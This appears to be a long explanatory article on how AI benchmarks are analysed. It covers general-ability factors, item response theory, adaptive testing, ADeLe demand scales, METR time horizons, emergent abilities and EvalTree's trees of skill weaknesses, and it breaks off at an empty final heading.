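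In further simulations, Sharma and colleagues gave models two or three abilities that correlated at 0.8, and the test detected them 79% of the time. At a correlation of 0.9, it detected them only about a third of the time, so the labels may still mark small differences despite the negative result.

Another of their tests gives evidence against a single ability. For each pair of subjects, they checked whether the models ranked in the same order. The median rank correlation was 0.43. In simulations with a single ability, it averaged 0.68 and was as low as 0.43 only 0.6% of the time. Several abilities that correlate at 0.5 or 0.6 would explain the 0.43, but the items would then almost certainly have formed clusters, and they didn't. None of the simulated structures reproduces both the low correlation and the lack of clusters.

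Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, found even less variety in the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models' scores in two subjects correlated at 0.95 on average, and at 0.99 for mathematics and physics. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories, but they fell into seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, for example, tested much the same skill.

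### What the main dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a weaker general dimension in the data behind the Capabilities Index. The analyst kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled each missing score with an average from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was borderline in the parallel analysis. The second component gave positive weight to operating a computer and playing a factory-building game, and negative weight to video questions and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o were among the lowest. The analyst takes this as slight evidence that Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not bring the same gains in advanced mathematics.

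Krakauer also looked for smaller dimensions by subtracting the first component from the scores and correlating what remained. GPQA Diamond still correlated with MATH (0.59), and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), but GSM8K and GPQA Diamond were now negatively correlated (−0.80). Krakauer infers two narrower abilities, reasoning and execution, in addition to the general one.

Much of the negative correlation follows from arithmetic. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five quantities with equal variances that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. This does not explain which pairs stay positive, so the two groups may be real, but the evidence for them comes from 19 models and a tenth of the variance.

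Sha and Zhao express the number of dimensions as a single figure, the effective dimensionality. If λᵢ is the share of variance in component i, it is

1 / Σ λᵢ².

*BenchScope* measures the number of dimensions as 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. With six components, the result is 1 if one holds all the variance and 6 if all hold equal shares. For 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the first component held 75.6% of the variance. If the other five split the rest equally, the result would be 1 / (0.756² + 5 × 0.0488²), or 1.71. Their shares are unequal, so the actual value is 1.66. "Roughly two dimensions" and "one component with 76% of the variance" therefore describe the same data, and *BenchScope* does not contradict the studies that find a dominant factor.

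Raw counts of dimensions can also be too high. BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, has an effective dimensionality of 29 when models complete partly written code, the highest for any benchmark. But only eight of its components exceeded those of randomly shuffled data, and at most two or three reappeared reliably when Sha and Zhao split the models into two halves.

Small dimensions can still matter at the top of a ranking. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six leaderboard scores, and the leader changed in 38% of them. When they kept the weights close to equal, it changed in 12%. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

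Zhu tested whether the smaller dimensions improve prediction. He or she hid each benchmark in turn and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven, using either their mean or three factors. The factors were estimated afresh each time from models outside the test group. For the four benchmarks of paid work, the mean accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors for 81%. The typical error fell from 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. This gain is small but statistically clear, and the other eight benchmarks showed a similar one. It appeared only with linear prediction methods. Methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate, did better with the mean.

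By the usual rule for counting factors, however, the same data have only one factor, and the four work benchmarks do not form their own. The two results differ because the tests have different thresholds. With 96 rows, a second component needs a variance of 1.57 to be distinguishable from random data, but a much smaller pattern can improve a prediction. A finding of "one factor" therefore means that any others were below the threshold, and they may still contain useful information.

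### From one factor to one number

All these percentages describe differences between models. A skill that all models have or all models lack produces no differences, so it doesn't affect the components. Sharma and colleagues had to remove 85 of their 513 items, about a sixth, because all 29 models got them wrong. In the earlier example, suppose no model on the market had skill D. Analysts would have to drop the D column, and the first component might then account for 100% of the remaining variance. The bank that needed D would still have no model for the job, and it couldn't learn this from the factor or the percentage.

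The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the table. Haznitrama and colleagues read their 75% as a sign that current benchmarks are redundant, and adapted three psychological tests to look for abilities that these benchmarks miss. Across ten models, the combined result correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks. But one part, picture puzzles about finding the missing figure in a pattern, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Both figures are rough with so few models, but they suggest that a skill the usual benchmarks do not test can be almost unrelated to the general dimension.

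Epoch AI's analyst offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever improves it improves everything. Or they may have many independent abilities that developers train at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark tables look much the same in both cases, but a high total score would predict success at a skill no developer has trained only if models have a single underlying ability.

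Samples that mix weak and strong models make the general dimension look larger. Suppose four small models each score 20 or 40 in coding and 20 or 40 in translation, with one model for each combination, and four large models do the same with scores of 60 and 80. The two scores are unrelated within each group, but they correlate at 0.8 across all eight models, and the first principal component explains 90% of the variance. A customer who has already decided on a large model would learn nothing about its translation score from its coding score.

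*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that on real leaderboards, the supposed general ability largely reflects model size. It proposes a structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size helps predict several capabilities, and these predict its benchmark scores, with an allowance for measurement error. When fitted to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the structured model had no dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data better than models that derive capabilities from principal components. Zhu reports that subtracting the effect of size from the scores lowered their mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

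Developers of the leading models seldom publish the models' sizes, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. In Krakauer's data, removing the time trend lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Krakauer also reports 64% for the most recent period, but that figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models.

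The general dimension remains after either adjustment. The adjustments also don't prove that it was an illusion, since larger and newer models are better at most things. The adjusted figures describe the choice buyers usually face, between models of about the same age and size. For these buyers, the total score is less informative than the headline percentages suggest.

Narrowing the sample of models can change the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks. Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlated at about +0.5 across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, but at −0.64 in a selection of 188 mostly well-known models. If two benchmarks have correlation r, the highest correlation that a positively weighted total can have with both at once is √((1 + r) / 2). When r is 0.79, the mean in Zhu's data, this limit is 0.95, so one number can summarise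 both benchmarks well. When r is −0.64, the limit is only 0.42.

Even when two abilities are very highly correlated, choosing the best models by one can miss some of the best in the other. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to 14,042 MMLU questions, and estimated one ability for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and another for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, but estimating both predicted held-out answers better than estimating a single ability. If two abilities with that correlation are normally distributed, about a fifth of the models in the top 5% for one fall outside the top 5% for the other.

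Non-STEM questions make up 78% of the test, so they dominate the total score. Of the 50 models with the highest totals, 46 were also in the top 50 for non-STEM subjects, but only 39 were in the top 50 for STEM. A team that used the total score to pick the 50 best models for STEM would have got 11 (22%) wrong. How much this matters depends on how far those 11 fall short, since models that narrowly miss the top 50 may be nearly as good as those that make it.

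Paquin and Jain go further and conclude that MMLU mainly measures recall of facts and undervalues reasoning. Their evidence for this is weaker. They treat STEM as a stand-in for reasoning, although college biology needs much recall and formal logic counts as non-STEM. They also measured complexity using nine features of the question text, which accounted for under 4% of the differences in difficulty.

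### Whether subscores do any better

Defenders of the single score can reply that subscores would often lead to worse choices, because a small part of a test gives a noisy result. Paquin and Jain's checks support this. When they replaced the STEM questions with an equal number drawn at random, ranking by the total still misidentified 14.4% of the top 50. When they drew whole subjects at random, the figure was 22.4%, as high as for STEM. Most of the 22% error for STEM therefore comes from using fewer questions, and the rest is no more than an arbitrary group of subjects would produce. Paquin and Jain also found seven pairs of duplicate models with nearly identical totals, whose STEM ranks differed by a median of 3 places and by as many as 23.

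The reply is also reasonable for Humanity's Last Exam, where only 22 of the 428 items in Sharma and colleagues' analysis were on chemistry. At the average accuracy of 17%, chance alone gives a chemistry subscore a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the total score. If chemistry ability closely follows general ability, the total can predict chemistry performance better than the subscore does. A customer who picks the model with the best chemistry subscore may be picking one that scored well by chance.

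But one number summarises a model well only when its strengths are fairly even. In Paquin and Jain's data, 83.5% of models had STEM and non-STEM abilities within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and for these models the total score loses little information. Qwen2-72B, a model with unusually strong reasoning, was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM than at non-STEM subjects. Its total score understates its STEM ability, and a buyer who sees only that score cannot tell that the model is an exception.

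Other ways of dividing a benchmark may still be useful, even though subject scores are weak. Sha and Zhao drew 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all used the same programming library and found an effective dimensionality of about 18. Tasks drawn from seven libraries gave about 19, so limiting the tasks to one library made almost no difference. When they picked the 100 tasks solved by the most similar sets of models, the figure dropped to about 10. The tasks do separate models in different ways, but their topic labels are a poor guide to which tasks do so similarly.

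## Where on a scale of difficulty a model begins to fail

The simplest way to add structure to a benchmark is to order its items by difficulty. This order does not depend on subject labels, which are a poor guide to how models differ. Evaluators can then look for a model's capability boundary, the difficulty at which it begins to fail. To decide how hard an item is, they can see which models fail it, judge what it requires, or measure how long people take to do it.

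### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates difficulty from the answers themselves. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use its two-parameter form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P is the probability that a model answers an item correctly, and θ is the model's ability. The item has a difficulty b, on the same scale as θ, and a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the probability rises with ability. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1:

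| Ability θ | a(θ − b) | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering it correctly. If a were 0.5, the three probabilities would be 0.38, 0.50 and 0.62, and the item would hardly separate weak models from strong ones. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

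Statisticians estimate θ, a and b by finding the values that make the answers of many models most probable. Once they have the item values, they can estimate a new model's ability from its answers alone.

This ability estimate can hide as much as a plain total. If all models answer the same items, the estimate depends only on the summed discriminations of the items a model got right, because the logarithm of the probability of the model's answers combines θ with those answers only in the term θ × Σ aⱼuⱼ, where uⱼ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all 100 items in the earlier example had the same discrimination, X, Y and Z would get exactly the same estimate. Hofmann and colleagues write that right answers to easy and hard items affect the estimate differently, but under this formula that holds only when models answer different items.

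On a test of five items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with a = 1, a model that solves only the three easiest and a model that solves only the three hardest both get an ability of about 0.59. Under the formula, the second pattern is about 400 (e⁶) times less probable than the first. An evaluator would notice the odd pattern by checking how well each model's answers fit the formula, but not by reading only the ability.

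### Adaptive testing

If a model gets nearly every easy item right, further easy items reveal little about it. In an adaptive test, a program therefore chooses each item in light of the answers so far. Hofmann and colleagues do this with Fisher information, which measures how much an answer helps to pin down the ability. For the two-parameter formula it is

a²P(1 − P).

The item with a = 1.5 and b = 1 provides 0.56 units of information about a model with θ = 1, but only 0.34 about one with θ = 0 or 2. With a = 0.5 it would provide at most 0.06, so nine such items would provide as much information as one with a = 1.5. The program gives the model the most informative unused item, re-estimates the model's ability, and repeats this for a set number of items.

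The researchers estimated the item values by fitting a separate IRT model to each of six benchmarks, using the answers of 102 language models. They then tested between 61 and 94 versions of each of six other models, saved during training. They checked validity by using a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same capability (ARC Challenge and MMLU are one such pair). With 10 items per benchmark, predictions from adaptive testing were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing items. Scores also rise and fall from one saved version to the next. With adaptive testing, these movements added up to 10.7 times the net improvement over training, compared with 28.3 times for the earlier method. On MMLU, adaptive testing did better on both measures than random selection with fifty times as many items.

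Adaptive testing improved on its strongest rival almost entirely by producing steadier scores. With 143 items, the two methods had rank errors of 8.6 and 8.7, but scores moved a total of 5.5 times their net improvement under adaptive testing and 17.9 times under the rival. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the better rank predictions to IRT and the smoother curves to the choice of items.

They also tried IRT models with several abilities, which did worse than those with one ability. Paquin and Jain, using data from 1,000 language models, found the opposite for MMLU. Data from about a hundred language models may be too little to estimate several abilities well. This limits the practical use of IRT on new, difficult benchmarks, which only a few dozen language models may have been tested on.

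### Difficulty defined by what an item requires

IRT difficulties also depend on which models took the test. If every model in the sample fails an item, its difficulty must lie above their abilities, but the answers don't show how far above. The ADeLe Team, which develops a rival method, objects that such scales shift whenever researchers add models and refit the data. Evaluators can avoid this shift by keeping the old item values fixed, as Hofmann and colleagues do when they test a new model. But even stable difficulty values don't explain why an item is hard.

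*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines difficulty by an item's demands. Its method, ADeLe, starts with 18 rubrics, which are written guides for grading. Eleven cover cognitive skills such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example items per level. In a well-known puzzle, the solver must work out that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

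The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to apply the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people graded a sample and agreed on a level for each item. GPT-4o's levels correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. For every item, the researchers also recorded the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

The levels show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. The ADeLe Team compared the dimensions that 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those they did measure. For nine of them, the two lists had nothing in common. The lists matched best for SciBench, a science test, where they shared two of the five dimensions that appeared on either. A benchmark can fail this comparison even if it asks about the right subject. TimeQA tests reasoning about time, but its items cover such a narrow range of levels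 that they can't show where a model's ability ends.

To find that point, Zhou and colleagues draw a success curve for each model on each dimension. At each level, they keep only items that make no higher demand on any other dimension. For natural science, 3,785 of the 16,108 items qualify. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and find the level where it crosses 50%. That level is the model's ability on the dimension, which for Llama 3.1 405B in natural science is 4.3.

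Unlike accuracy, this ability does not depend on the mix of items. Llama answered 62% of the natural science items correctly. If evaluators added 500 more copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at level 5 and its ability would stay the same.

The curves are less certain at the top of the difficulty scale. To fit them, the researchers add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. Some models are assigned abilities above 5, where there are few items, so these values depend partly on the artificial point.

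The 15 models tested ranged in overall accuracy from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI o1. A model's abilities on the knowledge dimensions depended mostly on its size. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did better at logic, working with quantities, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, though only about 300 items test the last of these.

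### Predicting success on a new item

A profile of abilities should also predict results. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, and an item has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail the item, because its ability on the second dimension is 2 and the item's demand is 4.

Zhou and colleagues make their main predictions with an assessor, a program that learns from a model's past results how the levels relate to success. They compare it with two assessors that work from the question's text. One represents the words as lists of numbers, and the other is a Llama model fine-tuned for this task. Each assessor's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to a randomly chosen item it failed, so guessing would score 0.5.

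| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word representations | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from known tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand levels therefore have no advantage over the trained Llama on familiar tasks, except that the assessor trains in 4 seconds instead of 300 hours. They help most with unfamiliar benchmarks, where the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained Llama.

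The predictions get worse for the strongest models. For o1, the figure dropped from 0.853 on known tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard items, because the best models still had a fair chance of success at level 5. They propose regrading the items now at 5+ on a second scale from 5 to 10+. The method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but the ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced quickly since the March 2025 preprint. Many of the limits of today's leading models are probably above the level that version 1.0 can measure.

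### Time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate, regardless of how long the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that this is a form of IRT. METR's original formula is

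log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the model's success rate on tasks that take people time t, and α and β are values fitted for each model. It is the two-parameter formula with log₂ t as the difficulty, β as the discrimination and α/β as the ability. Setting p to 0.5 gives a horizon of 2^(α/β).

Nguyen and Fithian used data on 228 automatically scored software tasks. About four engineers attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate.

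On this scale, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes. By early 2026 the leading models were near the top of the scale, and METR (2026) noted that they could do all but a few of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the set had few very long tasks, and the completion times for many of those were guesses.

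Using the January 2026 version of the scale, METR estimated that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the set with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

The 50% threshold does not show how quickly success falls off around it. Suppose two models both have a 4-hour horizon, but one has β = 1.2 and the other β = 0.6. By the formula, the first succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 108 minutes, and the second only on tasks of about 48 minutes. A firm that needs reliable work would prefer the first. METR has also tried a version with the same β for all models, which Nguyen and Fithian found to predict better. But in that version the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about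 a particular model.

A 50% success rate on 4-hour tasks can also mean two different things. The model may solve half of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it may have an even chance on each. Retrying a failed task is useless in the first case, but in the second it can work for a user who is able to check the result.

The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in these times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected if the error is the same for all tasks, because doubling every human time doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would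 change the growth rate, and could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

Length is also only one of several demands. The ADeLe Team points out that human time closely resembles one of its 18 dimensions, and argues that a single dimension predicts less than many. METR's own tests of judgement support this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

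*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam obtained these estimates by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, so the conversion may explain some of the gap. But a gap this large is a good reason not to apply a horizon for neatly specified software tasks to a company's everyday work.

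### What a step on the scale means

Equal steps in a model's time horizon need not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and estimated the shape of its relationship to human completion time from the data. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's straight line.

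Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Such a scale is needed to say that AI is improving exponentially or slowing down. A higher benchmark score is evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better.

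IRT does not escape the objection. Define a new ability T = exp(θ) and a new difficulty B = exp(b). The two-parameter formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + (B/T)^a),

which gives exactly the same probability for every answer. Now take three models with θ of 0, 1 and 2. On the original scale, progress from each to the next is steady. On the new scale their abilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so progress is accelerating. No set of right and wrong answers can show which scale is correct, because both fit equally well.

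The objection also applies to ADeLe. Zhou and colleagues say the abilities it covers lie on a ratio scale, on which 4 would be twice as much as 2. Agreement among graders on an item's level shows that they understand the order of the levels, but not that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

Renumbering a difficulty scale without reordering its tasks does not change a model's capability boundary in substance. If a model succeeds half the time at level 4, relabelling that level as 16 moves the boundary to 16, but the same tasks lie on either side of it. A user who wants to know which tasks a model can do needs only their order and the success rate at each level. The units matter to forecasters, who measure the distance between one boundary and the next.

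### Sudden gains behind smooth totals

Disputes about where models begin to fail started when researchers plotted scores against model size. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2022), the paper that introduced BIG-bench, found that overall performance rose smoothly as models grew, but on some tasks models stayed near chance up to a certain size and then improved abruptly. These "breakthrough" tasks often had several steps or a scoring rule that gave no credit for near misses. Scores on tasks that mostly required knowledge tended to improve gradually.

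The average score on a suite of tasks can rise smoothly even when the gain on every task is sudden. Suppose a suite has ten tasks, and each jumps from 0 to 100% at a different model size. If those sizes are evenly spaced, the average rises by 10 points at each one, which looks like steady progress but doesn't show which task will improve next.

Researchers called such sudden gains emergent abilities. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that scoring rules could create them. Suppose an answer has ten symbols, the model gets each one right with probability p, and errors are independent. If the whole answer must be right to score, the success rate is p¹⁰.

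| Accuracy per symbol | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the first column improves steadily, the second stays flat for a long stretch and then rises rapidly. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the sudden gains became gradual.

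Their argument is strong evidence against a sudden change inside the models, but users still face the boundary. An invoice with one wrong digit is still wrong, so a company that needs correct invoices would see success climb from 3% to 90%. Developers can use the finer score to see progress long before a model produces a correct invoice.

Zhou and colleagues use the same arithmetic to separate length from difficulty. If an item consists of ten simple additions and is marked correct only when all ten are right, a model that gets each addition right 95% of the time will fail 40% of such items. The item is hard, but it demands no more quantitative reasoning than a single addition. ADeLe therefore has a separate dimension for length.

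A total score can also hide changes that cancel out. If accuracy on the easy half of a test rises from 40% to 50% while accuracy on the hard half drops from 30% to 20%, the total stays at 35%. Wu and Lo found this pattern in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), where they sorted each task's questions by difficulty before comparing models of different sizes. On hard questions, performance first fell and then rose as models grew. On easy questions, it rose, fell for a while, and then rose steadily. Over a range of sizes the two trends cancelled out, so the total stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again.

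These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but they still demonstrate that a total score, whether it changes smoothly or stays flat, does not show how a model performs at each level of difficulty.

### Failures on easy items

It is tempting to treat a boundary as a guarantee that a model will succeed on everything easier. The curves themselves imply otherwise. In the two-parameter formula, a success rate of 99% requires

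θ − b = ln(99) / a,

which is 3.1 when a = 1.5. If a success curve with that slope crossed 50% at level 4.3, the model would reach 99% only on items at level 1.2 or below.

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), published in *Nature* by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. The researchers graded the items by how hard people find them. The models failed more often on items that people consider harder, a tendency the researchers call "difficulty concordance", but none was free of errors even at the lowest level of difficulty. Newer versions had improved more on the hard items than on the easy ones. They were also less likely to avoid a question, and often gave a plausible wrong answer instead.

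The later ADeLe results cover more dimensions and include reasoning models. Success again fell as demands rose, but how sharply depended on the dimension. The curves were steep for attention and for knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, so the boundary separated likely successes from likely failures well. They were much flatter for knowledge of social science, so a model's boundary there is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly. The assessor made errors even with all the levels combined. Given one item that a model solved and one that it failed, it gave the failed item the higher chance of success about one time in six.

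METR's tasks show a similar weakness at the short end. Difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a model that often fails half-hour tasks will fail 3-minute tasks nearly as often. ConsisEval tests whether a model that can answer a hard question can also answer an easier one, using pairs in which the hard question requires the skills needed for the easy one. A general scale of difficulty can't guarantee this overlap, because two items at neighbouring levels may have no skill in common.

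## Grouping test questions into trees and maps of skills

A single scale of difficulty can show where a model begins to fail, but not which skills it lacks. Evaluators can find those skills by grouping questions according to what they require. In a capability tree, each node represents a skill and covers the questions that test it, and the node's children represent narrower skills. Most benchmarks come with subject labels, which form a very shallow tree. Newer methods use a language model to name the skills each question requires and build a deeper tree from them.

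### How EvalTree builds a tree

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the differences a deeper tree can show within a single score on the mathematics benchmark MATH. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items that involved counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those that involved analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

The program builds its tree in four steps:

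1. **Name the skill.** A language model reads each item with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill it requires, leaving out the details of the question.
2. **Turn the phrases into numbers.** An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together.
3. **Split the items.** Starting with all items in one node, the program divides them into clusters, then divides each cluster in the same way, and so on down to single items.
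4. **Describe the nodes.** Working from the bottom up, a language model summarises the descriptions of each node's children in one phrase.

The splitting uses K-means, a standard clustering method. It places k centres among the items, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats until the groups settle. The user normally has to choose k. EvalTree instead tries every value from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score. For one item, let a be its average distance from the other items in its cluster, and b its average distance from the items in the nearest other cluster. The item's silhouette score is

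(b − a) / max(a, b).

An item with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, so it fits its own cluster much better than the nearest other cluster. An item nearer to another cluster than to its own gets a negative score. The program averages these scores over all the items. If no value of k gives a positive average, it stops splitting and attaches the items directly to the node.

The tree depends only on the benchmark, so evaluators can reuse it for any model by filling in that model's accuracy at each node.

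### Finding the weak nodes

EvalTree uses a rule to decide which level of the tree to report a weakness at. A weak skill also lowers the accuracy of every broader skill above it, so a list of the nodes with the lowest accuracy would contain many near-duplicates.

The user sets a threshold, such as 50%. At each node, a binomial test gives the probability of so few right answers if the model's true success rate were equal to the threshold. If that probability is below 5%, the node counts as weak. The program starts at the top of the tree and reports a node if it meets two conditions:

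- The node is weak and has at least 5 items.
- Every child with at least 20 items is weak too.

When it reports a node, it ignores everything below. Otherwise it moves down and applies the same rule to the children.

Zeng and colleagues explain the second condition with an algebra node whose children are "four operations" and "abstract algebra". Suppose that a model gets these results, and the threshold is 50%:

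| Node | Items | Right | Accuracy | Weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 200 | 80 | 40% | Yes |
| Four operations | 100 | 60 | 60% | No |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 20 | 20% | Yes |

A model with a true success rate of 50% would get 80 or fewer of 200 algebra items right only about 0.3% of the time, so algebra counts as weak. But the model handles one of algebra's two children, basic operations, fairly well, so EvalTree goes down a level and reports only the other child, abstract algebra. Reporting all of algebra would tell the developer to work on basic operations too. If the model had got 40 items right in each child, both would have been weak, and EvalTree would have reported algebra as a whole.

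The program does not correct for the number of tests it runs, so some of the weaknesses it reports will be due to chance, particularly at small nodes. But most of them also appear on new questions. When Zeng and colleagues sorted held-out questions into the tree by nearest cluster centre, accuracy on the questions in weak nodes was generally below the threshold.

### Comparisons with TextDiff and QualEval

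Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two methods that have no hierarchy. TextDiff shows a language model 50 items that the tested model failed and 50 that it solved, and asks for 20 possible weaknesses. It then keeps those on which the tested model's accuracy is lowest. QualEval has a language model derive a fixed list of skills, here 20, from the whole benchmark. It assigns each item to two of them and reports the skills with the lowest accuracy. (The researchers wrote their own version, as QualEval's code was not yet public.)

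Nobody knows the full list of a real model's weaknesses, so the researchers invented a model with ten. These were skills of varying breadth, such as "analyzing quadratic inequalities through factoring." The invented model had a 70% chance of correctly answering a question that needed none of these skills. The researchers multiplied that chance by 0.2 for each of the skills a question needed, which gave 14% for one skill and 2.8% for two. They drew right and wrong answers at random with these probabilities and gave the results to all three methods.

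Precision measures how many of the items behind the reported weaknesses also test a planted one. Recall measures how many of the items behind the planted weaknesses the report covers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. When each method named ten weaknesses on MATH, the results were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
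| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval covered almost all the planted weaknesses because its categories were broad. One planted weakness was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. EvalTree named the formulas, whereas QualEval described the weakness as solving "linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations". EvalTree also had the highest F1 for most other list lengths and for milder versions of the planted weaknesses.

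The simulation only tests for weaknesses that a short phrase about a skill can describe. A model that misreads long questions, whatever their topic, would lose accuracy throughout the tree. EvalTree could not separate the long questions from the short ones, because the skill phrases leave out details such as length.

A real model, Llama 3.1 8B, also had lower accuracy on held-out items testing the weaknesses EvalTree identified than on those testing the weaknesses the other methods identified. The model got 48.7% of all held-out MATH items right, but 60% of those on matrices and determinants, which TextDiff included in its list of ten weaknesses. QualEval's list included logical reasoning, on which the model did about as well as it did overall.

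EvalTree also costs less in language model use. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

Single-level categories remain a common alternative. Moayeri and colleagues (2024) also used a language model to sort benchmark items into one level of skills, called skill slices, but Zeng and colleagues did not include this method in these tests. When single-level categories can overlap, as in QualEval, they have the advantage that an item needing both trigonometry and counting can count towards both skills, while a tree like EvalTree's has to file it under one.

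### Training on the weaknesses

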